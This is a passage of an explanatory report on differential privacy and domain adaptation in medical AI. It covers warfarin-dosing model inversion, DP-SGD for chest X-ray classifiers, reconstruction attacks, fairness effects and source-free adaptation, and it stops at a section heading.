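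With the functional mechanism, an epsilon of 1 or less largely stopped the attack. At an epsilon of 1, the attack identified VKORC1 only about 5 percentage points better than guessing, and it did no better on patients in the training data than on others. At 5 and above, it did better on the training patients, and near 20 it worked almost as well as on a model with no protection. The synthetic tables revealed more than the functional mechanism at every epsilon.

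The ordinary model's doses were off by 15.9% on average, compared with roughly 21% for the fixed starting dose. (One sentence of the paper appears to swap these figures.) The private models' average error was much higher at small epsilons. The size of the error does not determine the harm, though, because underdoses and overdoses carry different risks, and doctors correct a bad first dose after measuring the patient's INR.

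To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated a clinical trial modeled on a real one. They drew patients from the 853 test records and followed each for 90 simulated days under three dosing policies. One policy gave everyone 10 mg a day for the first two days, while the other two set the first doses with either the ordinary model or a private one. Under those two policies, the model's prediction continued to influence doses until day 7. After that, all patients followed the same adjustment rules. The researchers calculated each patient's daily INR from a mathematical description of how the body absorbs and responds to warfarin. They then used figures from an earlier analysis of real patients to convert these readings into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

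The table gives the results for the functional mechanism, with risks relative to the fixed dose.

| Epsilon | Protection of VKORC1 | Death | Stroke | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 1 | Attack little better than guessing | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| 5 | Attack works better on training patients | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| 20 and 100 | Little or none | Lower | Lower | No significant difference |

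At an epsilon of 5 or less, the risk of death or another bad outcome with a private model was up to 1.26 times the risk with the fixed dose. Models trained on the synthetic tables followed much the same pattern, except that the risk of bleeding rose significantly only at an epsilon of 1 or less, and all the risks fell at an epsilon of 20 or more, where the formal privacy guarantee is almost worthless.

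Most of the privacy protection was lost before epsilon was high enough for safe doses, so no value tested gave both. The fixed dose uses no genetic data and reveals nothing, so a hospital that cared about both privacy and safety would have done better to use it instead of a model. The study is important because it gives the harm as extra strokes and deaths, which a hospital can weigh directly against the privacy that patients gain. If a developer reports only a few points of lost accuracy, the hospital has to guess whether the loss matters.

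The harm is an estimate, since no patient received a dose from a private model, and it depends on how well the simulation matches real bodies. The ordinary model had improved outcomes in earlier simulations, but randomised trials had not confirmed that genetic information helped. According to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, the agency that runs America's Medicare programme decided in 2009 not to pay routinely for the gene tests because it saw too little evidence that they improved patients' health. This doubt weakens the claim that noise deprives patients of a better treatment, but it does not affect the finding that the noisy models did worse than the fixed dose.

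### Inference from biology

The main criticism of the attack is that it relies on a general pattern in human biology, which differential privacy is not meant to hide. VKORC1 variants explain about 27% of the variation in stable warfarin doses, so someone can infer a patient's variant whether or not that patient was ever in the consortium's data.

Fredrikson and colleagues' own results support the criticism. Their attack was only about 3 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients outside it. It beat guessing by 22 points, so roughly 19 of those points came from the general link between genes and dose. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) defines the attacker's advantage as how much better the attack does on people in the training data than on people in the general population. By that measure, the warfarin model leaked some information about its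 training patients, but far less than the 22-point figure suggests.

The 19 points would not make the model personal data under the EDPB's comparison with and without a person's record. The remaining 3 points are harder to classify.

The researchers had anticipated part of this, writing that differential privacy does not explicitly aim to protect attributes such as a gene variant. They also pointed out that others had promoted it for that purpose, including for hiding patients' diseases, so it was reasonable to test whether it would work. A patient may also care little whether an insurer inferred their genetic marker from their own record or from 2,644 other people's. But if the complaint is that medicine has discovered a link between a gene and a dose, adding noise can help only by hiding that link, which the dosing model is meant to use.

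### Private regression with less noise

The other criticism is that the study tested methods that added far more noise than necessary. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, returned to the same patients with a simpler method called output perturbation. Fredrikson was one of the researchers, so this was partly a correction of the earlier result. They trained the regression with a penalty on large coefficients and added noise only to the finished coefficients:

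$$\bar{w} = \arg\min_{\|w\| \le R} \left( L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 \right), \qquad \text{published model} = \bar{w} + \text{noise}$$

$L(w)$ is the average error of a model with coefficients $w$, $R$ limits how large the coefficients can be, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits how far any one patient's data can move the coefficients, so hiding that patient's influence takes less noise. The noise required also shrinks as epsilon or the number of patients grows. But if $\lambda$ is too large, the penalty itself makes the doses inaccurate.

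A developer who tries several values of $\lambda$ on the patients' records and keeps the best one reveals something about those records. Wu and colleagues tried a private selection procedure, which has to divide the records among the candidate values and so leaves fewer to train each model. They also tried a formula that sets $\lambda$ using only the number of patients, the number of features and epsilon. The formula did better at small epsilons, giving models almost as accurate as the ordinary one at an epsilon of 0.1, while the selection procedure required 0.3.

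At an epsilon of 0.2, the functional mechanism had a mean squared error of 22.57, compared with 1.82 for an idealised version of the new method. The version with the formula performed almost identically to the idealised one. Wu and colleagues also repeated the simulated trial and found much smaller risks of death, bleeding and stroke than with the functional mechanism, especially at small epsilons. The 2014 conclusion that differential privacy makes warfarin dosing dangerous therefore applies only to the two methods tested in that study.

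But the more accurate private models were also easier to invert. At an epsilon of 0.2, the attack correctly identified the VKORC1 variant for 45% of patients with the new method and 35% with the functional mechanism. Always guessing the most common variant is right about 36% of the time, so the functional mechanism had protected the gene by producing a nearly useless model. Training on more data also made the models both more accurate and easier to invert. When Wu and colleagues fixed epsilon at 0.5 and increased the share of the available data used for training from 10% to 90%, the error fell from 5.05 to 2.9 and the attack's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, although the formal privacy guarantee had not changed.

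This fits the argument about biology, because a dosing model has to capture the link between gene and dose, and anyone who has an accurate one can use it to infer a patient's gene from the dose as well as the dose from the gene. Wu and colleagues left open whether this should count as a privacy failure. They noted that it is irrelevant to someone who cares only about differential privacy, but that some medical professionals worry about it.

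Later theory also suggests that the accuracy problem shrinks with more data. A linear regression needs only certain totals from the records, such as the sum of each feature multiplied by the dose. A developer can add noise to those totals and compute the model from them. *Efficient differentially private learning improves drug sensitivity prediction* (2016) contains a proof that the resulting coefficients approach the non-private ones as the number of patients grows, much as noise matters less in a large count. The proof gives little assurance of accuracy for a hospital with 200 patients, and it covers linear regression, which has far fewer coefficients to protect than a neural network.

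Neither more data nor a better private method would stop someone from inferring a gene variant from a dose. For cases where privacy and usefulness conflict this directly, Fredrikson and colleagues suggested strict limits on who can use the model. A hospital could let only its own doctors query the dosing model. But it could then no longer publish the coefficients, which had let other hospitals check and use models like the consortium's.

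## Chest X-ray classifiers trained with differential privacy

The warfarin models were linear regressions with few coefficients, so researchers could add noise once, to the training formula or to the finished model. A neural network that reads chest X-rays has tens of millions of adjustable numbers (parameters), and it is very hard to calculate how much one patient's scan could change them. Developers therefore usually add noise throughout training, using differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). DP-SGD was the most widely used method in the 74 studies that Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*.

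### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training proceeds in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of scans, compares the model's predictions with the correct labels, and calculates a gradient. This is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction and strength of the adjustment that would reduce the error. A scan that the model gets badly wrong tends to produce a large gradient, so an unusual patient can have a lot of influence on the result. DP-SGD limits that influence at every step:

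1. Pick a batch at random, giving every scan the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each scan.
3. Clip the gradients. If one is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$ and keep its direction.
4. Add the clipped gradients together.
5. Add random noise to every number in the sum. Its typical size is $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
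6. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters a small distance accordingly.
7. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the budget.

Steps 3 to 6 produce the noisy gradient

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + \text{noise}\right)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of scan $i$, $\|g_i\|$ is its length and $L$ is the expected batch size.

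Suppose a toy model has two parameters, the clipping limit is 5 and the noise multiplier is 1. An ordinary scan has the gradient (1, 2), whose length is about 2.2, so clipping leaves it unchanged. An unusual scan has the gradient (6, 8), whose length is 10, so clipping halves it to (3, 4). The two add up to (4, 6). The noise added to each number has a typical size of 5. If the noise happens to be −3 and 2, the sum becomes (1, 8). Dividing by 2, the number of scans, then gives (0.5, 4) instead of (2, 3), so the result is a poor guide to how the model should change.

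If the unusual scan is in a batch with 127 ordinary ones, the clipped gradients add up to (130, 258). Adding the same noise gives (127, 260), and dividing by 128 gives about (0.99, 2.03), very close to the (1.02, 2.02) without noise. Leaving out the unusual scan would change the sum by only (3, 4), less than the typical noise, so an observer could not easily tell whether that patient was in the batch.

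One training step reveals little, but training takes thousands of steps. Because each step draws fresh noise, developers can prove that the total privacy loss is much lower than the sum of the losses from each step. Mohammadi and colleagues approximate the total as growing with the square root of the number of steps, so 10,000 steps use roughly 100 times as much of the privacy budget as one step, rather than 10,000 times as much. Doctors can then query the finished model as often as they like without using more of the budget, but retraining it on the same patients does use more.

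### Why small datasets suffer most

Private training is much harder for a small hospital. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) used batches of about 128 scans for every dataset. Their smallest training set had 12,000 scans from Vietnam, and their largest had 137,902 from a hospital in Aachen, Germany. Each Vietnamese scan was therefore more than 11 times as likely as a German one to be in any given batch, and needed more noise to hide it. To keep epsilon at or below 1, they used a noise multiplier of 2.91 for the Vietnamese data and 1.06 for the German data.

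The privacy budget also ran out sooner on the smaller, Vietnamese dataset. When the researchers started from a model trained on everyday photographs, they had used nearly all of it after about 3,800 steps, compared with about 38,800 on the German data. The Vietnamese data therefore allowed about a tenth as many updates, each with nearly three times the noise. Smaller batches would not solve the problem, because the noise would then be larger relative to the sum of the gradients.

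The noise is also far larger in a real network than in the toy example. This network had 49.5 million parameters and a clipping limit of 4. Even with the German data, the noise across all parameters had a length of about 30,000, while the sum of 128 clipped gradients can have a length of at most 512. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and mostly cancels out, while the useful gradients keep pointing in similar directions. But this takes many steps, and the privacy budget limits their number. A model that already does most of what the hospital needs should therefore lose less accuracy than one trained from scratch.

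### Five starting points for the same classifier

Developers usually start with a model already trained on other data (pretraining), rather than with random parameters, and adjust it to their own data (fine-tuning). Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested how much the choice of starting model matters under differential privacy. They used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets, two from the United States and one each from Vietnam, Spain and Germany. The task was to recognise collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, or the absence of any finding.

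They fine-tuned the same network on each dataset from five starting points. One had random parameters. Another had been pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday photographs, and a third was DINOv3, which its developers had trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled web images. For the other two, they pretrained the network on 153,255 labelled chest X-rays from a sixth dataset, MIMIC-CXR, once normally and once with DP-SGD. They fine-tuned each version without privacy and with epsilon limits of 1, 3, 6 and 9, for a total of 125 training runs. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five datasets.

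| Starting point | Epsilon at most 1 | Epsilon at most 9 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 52.1% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Everyday photographs | 66.8% | 72.6% | 84.6% |
| Web images without labels | 73.2% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained privately | 77.2% | 77.9% | 84.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 82.1% | 83.0% | 87.1% |

Without differential privacy, models trained from the four pretrained starting points scored within 3 percentage points of each other, so a hospital could reasonably use whichever was easiest to get. With an epsilon of at most 1, pretraining on X-rays beat pretraining on photographs by 15.3 points. The starting point also mattered more than the epsilon limit. Raising it from 1 to 9 increased the AUROC of the X-ray-pretrained model by only about 1 point, and the photograph-pretrained model at 9 still scored well below the X-ray-pretrained model at 1.

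Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition and each model performs at its average sensitivity and specificity in the study. The non-private model pretrained on X-rays would miss 19 sick patients and raise 197 false alarms. Its private version, with an epsilon of at most 1, would miss 22 and raise 251. The private model pretrained on photographs would miss 33 and raise 368.

For models pretrained on photographs, training with differential privacy at an epsilon of at most 1 lowered the AUROC from 88.5% to 59.4% on the Vietnamese dataset and from 88.2% to 73.2% on the German dataset. For models pretrained on X-rays, the AUROC fell from 94.3% to 90.5% on the Vietnamese dataset and from 88.8% to 83.5% on the German dataset. X-ray pretraining therefore removed most of the loss in AUROC that differential privacy caused on these small datasets.

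It is less clear how much the Vietnamese scans contributed to that 90.5%. The researchers kept the version of each model that did best on a separate validation set, which in this case came after only two passes through the data. The starting model already recognised the same five findings, and further noisy training seems to have made it worse. The researchers did not measure how well the starting model worked on the Vietnamese scans before fine-tuning. A hospital in this position might do nearly as well using the pretrained model unchanged, without training on its own patients' records.

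The models pretrained on X-rays had a second advantage, because their pretraining used the same five labels as the final test. This complicates the claim in the paper's title that the type of pretraining image matters more than the training method. The researchers had no model pretrained on X-rays without labels, so they couldn't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the labels. When fine-tuning with privacy, they also used half the learning rate for the X-ray models that they used for the others. The results still support the practical advice to start from a model that already does something similar, but it is less certain why this works.

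### Training fewer parameters and moving to other hospitals

A hospital can also reduce the noise by training fewer parameters. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), it freezes the existing network and trains small additions to it. This reduced the trained parameters from 49.5 million to about 2.2 million, which makes the noise vector almost five times shorter. On the Vietnamese data, the X-ray-pretrained model reached 92.5% with LoRA at an epsilon of at most 1, compared with 90.5% when the researchers trained every parameter. They tried LoRA on only one other dataset, Stanford's CheXpert, and there too it recovered about half of the performance lost to privacy. Photograph-pretrained models gained more, 10 points on average, but still performed worse than the X-ray-pretrained ones.

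*Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, suggests why training only part of a network can help. A classifier first turns a scan into a set of features, and its final layer turns those features into predictions. The researchers froze the features of privately trained models and trained a new final layer without noise. On the Spanish dataset, this raised the AUROC of the model pretrained on photographs from 74.5% to 82.5% at an epsilon of 1. Much of the useful information was still in the features, but the original final layer used it poorly. However, a new final layer trained on patients' records can leak information too. Training it privately would add noise or use more of the privacy budget, and the researchers have not yet measured how much of the gain would remain.

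X-ray pretraining also helped when models were tested on data from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, for each dataset in turn. At an epsilon of at most 1, models pretrained on X-rays averaged 76.5% and models pretrained on photographs averaged 62.9%. Pretraining on photographs did slightly better only on the German dataset, at 67.4% compared with 66.2%. Those scans came mainly from intensive care, while the pretraining scans came from patients at an emergency department. A hospital may therefore need a starting model pretrained on scans from a similar kind of ward as well as the same kind of scanner.

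The computing cost was moderate. A pass through the data took about twice as long with DP-SGD as without it.

### Protecting the patients used for pretraining

The best starting model was itself trained on patient data, the MIMIC-CXR scans from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose review board waived individual consent for their use in research. The scans are de-identified, but a model trained on them can still leak information about them. If a hospital fine-tunes this model with differential privacy, the guarantee covers only its own patients, not those in Boston. Under the EDPB's opinion on AI models, a European hospital that acquires such a model may also have to check whether it was trained lawfully.

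This is why the researchers also pretrained a version with DP-SGD. When fine-tuned with an epsilon of at most 1, it had an average AUROC of 77.2%, so protecting the Boston patients lowered the average by 4.9 points. It still did better than all three starting points that used no patient data. When the hospital's own fine-tuning did not need to be private, web images were a slightly better starting point, at 85.7% compared with 84.4%.

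The two groups of patients did not get equal protection. The epsilon for pretraining was 7.93, which could raise an observer's confidence that a scan was in the data from 50% to about 99.96%. This is a weak formal guarantee, though it limits how much the model can depend on any one scan. Both guarantees also apply to each scan rather than each patient. The average patient in the German dataset has between three and four scans, so an epsilon of 1 per scan may mean 3 or 4 per patient.

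Google has tried private pretraining on a much larger scale with VaultGemma, a language model released in September 2025. Google trained the model, which has about one billion parameters, with DP-SGD from the start, on general text rather than medical records. Its epsilon is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. This protects a fact that appears in a single sequence, but gives much less protection to one repeated across many sequences. Google judged the model comparable to models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier, a far larger loss of performance than the X-ray researchers saw when they pretrained privately.

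### Results on other kinds of medical data

Mohammadi and colleagues concluded from 74 studies that private models, particularly in imaging, can remain clinically acceptable with an epsilon of about 10, but that an epsilon of about 1 often causes a substantial loss. The results they collected vary considerably.

| Task | Measure | No privacy | Strict budget | Looser budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
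| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 89.7% | 84.0% (epsilon 0.5) | 87.4% (7.9) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUROC | 99.7% | 92.0% (0.5) | 99.3% (8.0) |
| Speech disorders | Accuracy | 99.1% | 88.3% (0.9) | 95.3% (7.5) |
| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69.1% | 43% (3) | 61.2% (10) |

The losses on speech and skin data were larger, which the reviewers attribute to smaller datasets, more varied inputs and harder tasks. In one study of tissue slides, accuracy was 81% at an epsilon of 2.9 but 78% at an epsilon of 10, although the weaker privacy at 10 should have raised it. Differences of a few points between single experiments may therefore mean little.

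The chest X-ray study qualifies the reviewers' conclusion about an epsilon of 10. When the model was pretrained on photographs, training with an epsilon of at most 9 still lowered AUROC by 12 points, which few doctors would call acceptable. A hospital therefore can't judge from the privacy budget alone whether its model will be good enough. The review and the chest X-ray study also share several authors, including Tayebi Arasteh, whose earlier work supplied three of the four rows in the table, so neither independently confirms the other.

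Results are hard to compare, partly because many researchers leave out essential details. Some give no value for delta, the small probability that the guarantee fails, or don't explain how they calculated the total privacy budget. A hospital relying on such a study in its impact assessment could not work out what protection the model provided. Relatively few researchers test several budgets on the same data, which also makes comparison difficult.

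### Whether very large budgets protect anyone

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, argued that hospitals may not need small privacy budgets. They focused on reconstruction, in which an attacker rebuilds a patient's scan. They trained models from random parameters on 1.3 million radiology images, 10,015 skin photographs and 131 CT scans of the liver. The models trained on liver scans had to outline tumours. The table gives the overlap between the model's outlines and the experts' (the Dice score, where 100% is perfect) and the share of scans that an attacker could rebuild.

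| Epsilon | Tumour overlap | Worst-case limit on rebuilt scans | Rebuilt in a realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 18.0% | 0% |
| 20 | 5.6% | 74.2% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 29.7% | 100% | 0% |
| No differential privacy | 28.4% | 100% | 100% |

The worst-case attacker already has the scan and only needs to match it to the model, while the realistic attacker runs the central server in a federated learning project. This second attacker secretly redesigns the model so that a hospital's update contains a copy of the scan behind it, and sets the batch size to one. Without noise, the attack recovered nearly every scan. With noise set to an epsilon of a billion, it recovered none, and the model was as accurate as one trained without noise. The skin models showed the same pattern. On the radiology images, a model trained with an epsilon of a trillion achieved about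 99% of the ordinary model's score.

A small amount of noise can stop an attacker from reconstructing a training image, because an image consists of millions of values and small errors in the model update spoil the copy. Membership inference is much harder to prevent, since the attacker only needs to learn whether an image was in the training data. Ziller and colleagues concluded that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent, because a minimal amount barely reduces accuracy.

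Many privacy researchers regard such budgets as meaningless. Some say the same of budgets between 8 and 32, as Ziller and colleagues acknowledge. The formal guarantee limits the change in probabilities to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which has more than 400 million digits when epsilon is a billion. A limit that large rules out nothing, so the only evidence of protection is that the attack failed. A better attack could succeed later, and a hospital that had already published its model could not add more noise. Ziller and colleagues accept this and warn against treating their results as permission to use any budget.

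Other experiments are less reassuring than their 0% result. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, a review by Mohammadi and colleagues released as a preprint in 2025, describes two studies in which DP-SGD greatly reduced the quality of reconstructed data but did not eliminate the leak. In another study, some membership inference attacks still worked when the noise was weak.

The attack recovers images from updates during training, so it is mostly irrelevant to a hospital that trains alone and publishes only the finished model. Even in a federated project, a hospital could discover the attack by inspecting the model that the server sent. When the researchers used a normal batch of 3,328 radiology images, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of them, even without noise. The noise is a useful second defence against a dishonest server, but the experiment doesn't establish that a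 published model is safe.

The disagreement over membership inference is more fundamental. Ziller and colleagues think it matters little in practice, because the attacker needs a copy of the patient's record and would usually learn only that the record was in the dataset. This argument is fairly convincing for a general collection of chest X-rays, but much less so for scans from an HIV clinic, where inclusion alone reveals a diagnosis. The researchers agree that small privacy budgets remain necessary where membership is sensitive.

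European law supports part of their argument, since the EDPB's test for anonymity is closer to their realistic attacker than to the all-powerful one assumed in the mathematics of differential privacy. But the test also covers membership inference, so a hospital could not call its model anonymous just because reconstruction attacks had failed. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, call the exact privacy budget a matter of policy. Experiments can estimate the risk and loss of accuracy at each budget, but they cannot determine how much risk patients should accept.

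On balance, a very large privacy budget is better than no noise, provided that the hospital states the number and does not present it as a strong guarantee. A budget that large may also be unnecessary where a good starting model exists. Ziller and colleagues rejected pretraining on medical images because it could leak those patients' data. Private pretraining on chest X-rays addresses this problem, and a chest X-ray model that starts from it can still be useful at an epsilon of 1. For tumours in three-dimensional liver scans, the researchers had no comparable collection for pretraining, and the trade-off between privacy and a working model was much more severe.

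### Effects on older patients and other groups

A classifier can perform well on average and still fail for some patients. DP-SGD could worsen these failures in two ways. Clipping shrinks the large gradients that unusual scans tend to produce. The added noise also obscures more of the signal from a small group, because that group contributes few gradients to each sum.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared results by sex and across three age bands. At an epsilon of at most 1, the average AUROC gap between the best and worst age bands ranged from 3.6 to 7.2 points, depending on the starting model. The gap between the sexes was under 2 points. Results were usually worst for people aged 70 or over. Group size cannot fully explain this, because more than a quarter of the scans in three of the five datasets come from that age band. Chest X-ray models are also known to perform unevenly across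 ages without privacy noise.

Adding noise had mixed effects on the age gap. Compared with non-private training, the gap grew from 3.9 to 4.4 points with ordinary X-ray pretraining, from 6.1 to 7.2 with private X-ray pretraining, and from 5.0 to 6.2 with web images. It shrank slightly with photographs, from 6.6 to 6.2. With random initial parameters it shrank from 4.8 to 3.6, but only because the model was close to guessing for everyone, so a hospital that compared models only by this gap would choose the least accurate one.

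The score for the worst-served group averaged 78.2% with non-private X-ray pretraining, 69.7% with private X-ray pretraining and 61.3% with pretraining on photographs. Protecting the Boston patients' privacy therefore lowered this group's score by 8.5 points, compared with 4.9 points for the overall average.

Earlier results also conflict. In the 2024 study by Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, private training on a large set of chest X-rays largely did not widen the gaps by age or sex, but in a study of speech disorders it especially harmed some age groups. The speech dataset was smaller, which may explain the difference, but there is too little evidence to be sure. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that examined fairness, and most of the evaluations they found used a single privacy budget.

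The law gives hospitals a reason to investigate. In *The unfair side of Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, Calvi, Malgieri and Kotzinos (2024) point out that fairness is a principle of the GDPR, and that European regulators take it to include non-discrimination. A hospital therefore can't justify a model that works badly for older patients just by saying that the noise protects their privacy. Calvi and colleagues also warn that privacy techniques may make bias harder to detect. To compare groups, a hospital has to know who belongs to them, but ethnic origin is special category data, whose use Article 9 restricts. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues could not test for racial differences in 2026 because their lists of scans did not include race or ethnicity.

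## Adapting a hospital's model without its patient data

A hospital with few scans loses the most accuracy when it trains with differential privacy, so it may prefer to use a finished model from a larger hospital. But that model may be less accurate on the new hospital's scanners and patients, and the drop can be extreme if the type of scan also changes. In *Unified and Semantically Grounded Domain Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a network to outline abdominal organs on MRI scans and ran it on CT scans. Its Dice score, which measures overlap with the experts' outlines, was only 9.4%.

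In ordinary domain adaptation, developers train a model on the original hospital's labelled scans and the new hospital's unlabelled scans together. They typically train it to diagnose the labelled scans correctly and to represent both sets similarly, so that what it learns from the labelled scans also works on the unlabelled ones. The new hospital doesn't have to label its scans, but whoever trains the model needs both sets, which privacy law, a contract or the original hospital's own policy may prohibit.

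Source-free domain adaptation uses only the trained model and the new hospital's unlabelled scans. The original hospital sends the model, keeps its patient records and takes no further part, so the new hospital can adapt the model years later.

### How the standard method works

Many later methods build on SHOT (Source Hypothesis Transfer), which Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) introduced in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* It treats a network as two parts. A feature extractor turns each scan into a list of numbers, called features, and a classifier turns the features into a probability for each diagnosis. SHOT keeps the classifier fixed and changes the extractor until the new scans produce features that the old classifier can interpret:

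1. Copy the original model and freeze its classifier.
2. Run the model on every new scan, and record the features and the probabilities.
3. Calculate the typical features of each diagnosis by averaging over all the new scans, giving more weight to scans that the model considers likely to show it.
4. Give each scan the provisional label of the diagnosis whose typical features are closest to its own. Then recalculate the averages from these labels and assign the labels again.
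5. Retrain the extractor to agree with the provisional labels, and to make predictions that are confident for each scan and varied across all of them.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the updated extractor.

In step 5, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_{ik}\log p_{ik} \;+\; \sum_{k}\bar{p}_k\log\bar{p}_k \;-\; \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i}\log p_{i\hat{y}_i}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability of diagnosis $k$ for scan $i$, $\bar{p}_k$ is its average over all $n$ scans, $\hat{y}_i$ is the provisional label of scan $i$, and $\beta$ sets how much the labels count.

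The first term rewards confidence. With two diagnoses, a prediction of 60% to 40% adds 0.67 to the average, while one of 95% to 5% adds 0.20. On its own, this term would favour a useless model that declares every patient healthy with complete certainty. The second term counters this, since it is 0 for that model and −0.69 for one that splits its predictions evenly between the two diagnoses. The third term penalises disagreement with the provisional labels.

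Liang and colleagues use an example to show why the labels are necessary. An image belongs to the second of five categories, but the model gives the first category a probability of 40% and the second 30%. Training for confidence could push the first category to 100%, making the model certain of the wrong answer. The provisional label corrects the mistake if the image's features are closest to those typical of the second category, but otherwise makes it worse.

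### How much accuracy the missing records cost

Wang and colleagues built a network that can adapt with or without the original scans, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two. It uses a small set of typical organ shapes, learned from the original scans and stored in the model, instead of SHOT's provisional labels. To adapt the network without the original scans, they froze these shapes and trained other parts of it to reconstruct the new scans. They tested it on two types of heart MRI and on adapting from abdominal MRI to CT. The table gives the average overlap with the experts' outlines.

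| Training | Heart | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.2% | 9.4% |
| Source-free adaptation | 83.1% | 87.0% |
| Adaptation with both sets of scans | 84.1% | 89.7% |

Adapting the model without the original scans lowered its score by 1.0 point on the heart and 2.7 points on the abdomen. Both differences are within the experiment's uncertainty, and the abdominal test used only five CT scans. The heart scans came from 45 patients, each scanned in several ways, so the model was applied to a new type of scan from mostly the same patients, whereas two real hospitals would also have different patients.

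The drop in score was much larger with older methods. The best older source-free method in the comparison scored 72.5% on the heart and 76.4% on the abdomen, while the best older methods with access to both sets of data scored 82.5% and 88.5%. A hospital that gave up the original records would therefore have lost 10 to 12 points.

Wang and colleagues did not include a model trained on labelled local scans in their comparison, but *UPL-SFDA* (2023) includes one in another heart MRI experiment. Without adaptation, the average overlap was 80.6–81.5% in three new settings. Source-free adaptation raised it to 85.4–87.5%, which was close to the result of training on labelled local scans in one setting and better than it in the other two.

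Training on local labels does not always give the most accurate model, because a hospital may have too few labelled scans. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for the detection of cardiomegaly* reports this pattern for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where adaptation with both datasets usually beat training on a small labelled local set.

### When adaptation reinforces its own errors

Source-free methods usually learn from the original model's predictions, so they work best when those predictions are fairly good. In the tests reported in *UPL-SFDA*, the unadapted model had an overlap of about 81%. When Wang and colleagues applied the same method to the abdominal scans, where the unadapted model scored 9.4%, it reached only 44.4%, though they may also have tuned it less carefully than its developers did. Another source-free method scored 2.6%, worse than no adaptation.

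Suppose a new scanner produces brighter images, and the model misclassifies most pneumonia cases as healthy. The average for "healthy" scans then includes features from many sick patients, so more sick patients are labeled healthy in the next round. Retraining on these labels makes the model confident that all of them are healthy. The training loss falls throughout, so a hospital without true labels sees no sign of the errors.

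*Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Geospatial Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that SHOT itself lowered the overlap score by 15.6 points, to 33.2%, in a test on three-dimensional survey data. The researchers attributed the drop to the way SHOT matches each point to the nearest category.

Rare diseases cause a different problem, because SHOT's variety term pushes the model towards predicting each diagnosis equally often. In *Source‐free domain adaptation for multi‐institutional chest X‐ray images*, Kim, Lee and Cho (2026) adapted a tuberculosis detector from one hospital to six others. They dropped the variety term, ranked the new scans by how likely each seemed to show tuberculosis, and labelled the top half as positive. At one hospital only 26 of 323 patients had the disease, so at least 135 of the provisional positive labels were wrong.

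The average F1 score still rose from 34.3% to 71.5%, but the average AUROC rose only from 79.1% to 79.9%, and it fell slightly at two hospitals. The original model had ranked patients reasonably well but given nearly all of them a probability below 50%, so it missed most cases. Adaptation mainly raised these probabilities. A hospital might have achieved much of the F1 gain by lowering the alarm threshold.

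These F1 scores also come from test samples with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. On such a sample, a model that catches 70% of cases and wrongly flags 30% of healthy people has an F1 of 70%. At the hospital with 26 cases, the same model would correctly flag about 18 patients and wrongly flag about 89, and its F1 would be about 27%.

Even when adaptation works, a hospital may be unable to tell which adapted model to use. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained over 80,000 models for eleven changes of setting, using chest X-rays, brain scans and eye scans. The best adapted models had an average accuracy of 84.5%, weighting sick and healthy people equally, compared with 87.5% for models trained on labelled local data. But identifying these best adapted models required labels. The researchers also tried 13 ways of choosing a model without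 labels, and even the most successful one in each test picked models that averaged 78.2%.

In one test on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, the best adapted model scored 93.2%, but the best choice made without labels scored 85.7%, below the best unadapted model's 88.2%. Labelling 25 scans in this test, and 5% of the images available for choosing a model in the other tests, raised the average across all eleven tests to 79.5%.

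Xiong and colleagues adapted their models with both datasets, and four of the 13 selection methods also need the original data. A hospital that receives only a model cannot use those four. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting their heart model with labelled scans from five patients, so their 83.1% depended on some local labels. A hospital that plans to use source-free adaptation should probably pay a radiologist to label a small test set first.

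### Whether the model gives away what the records would have

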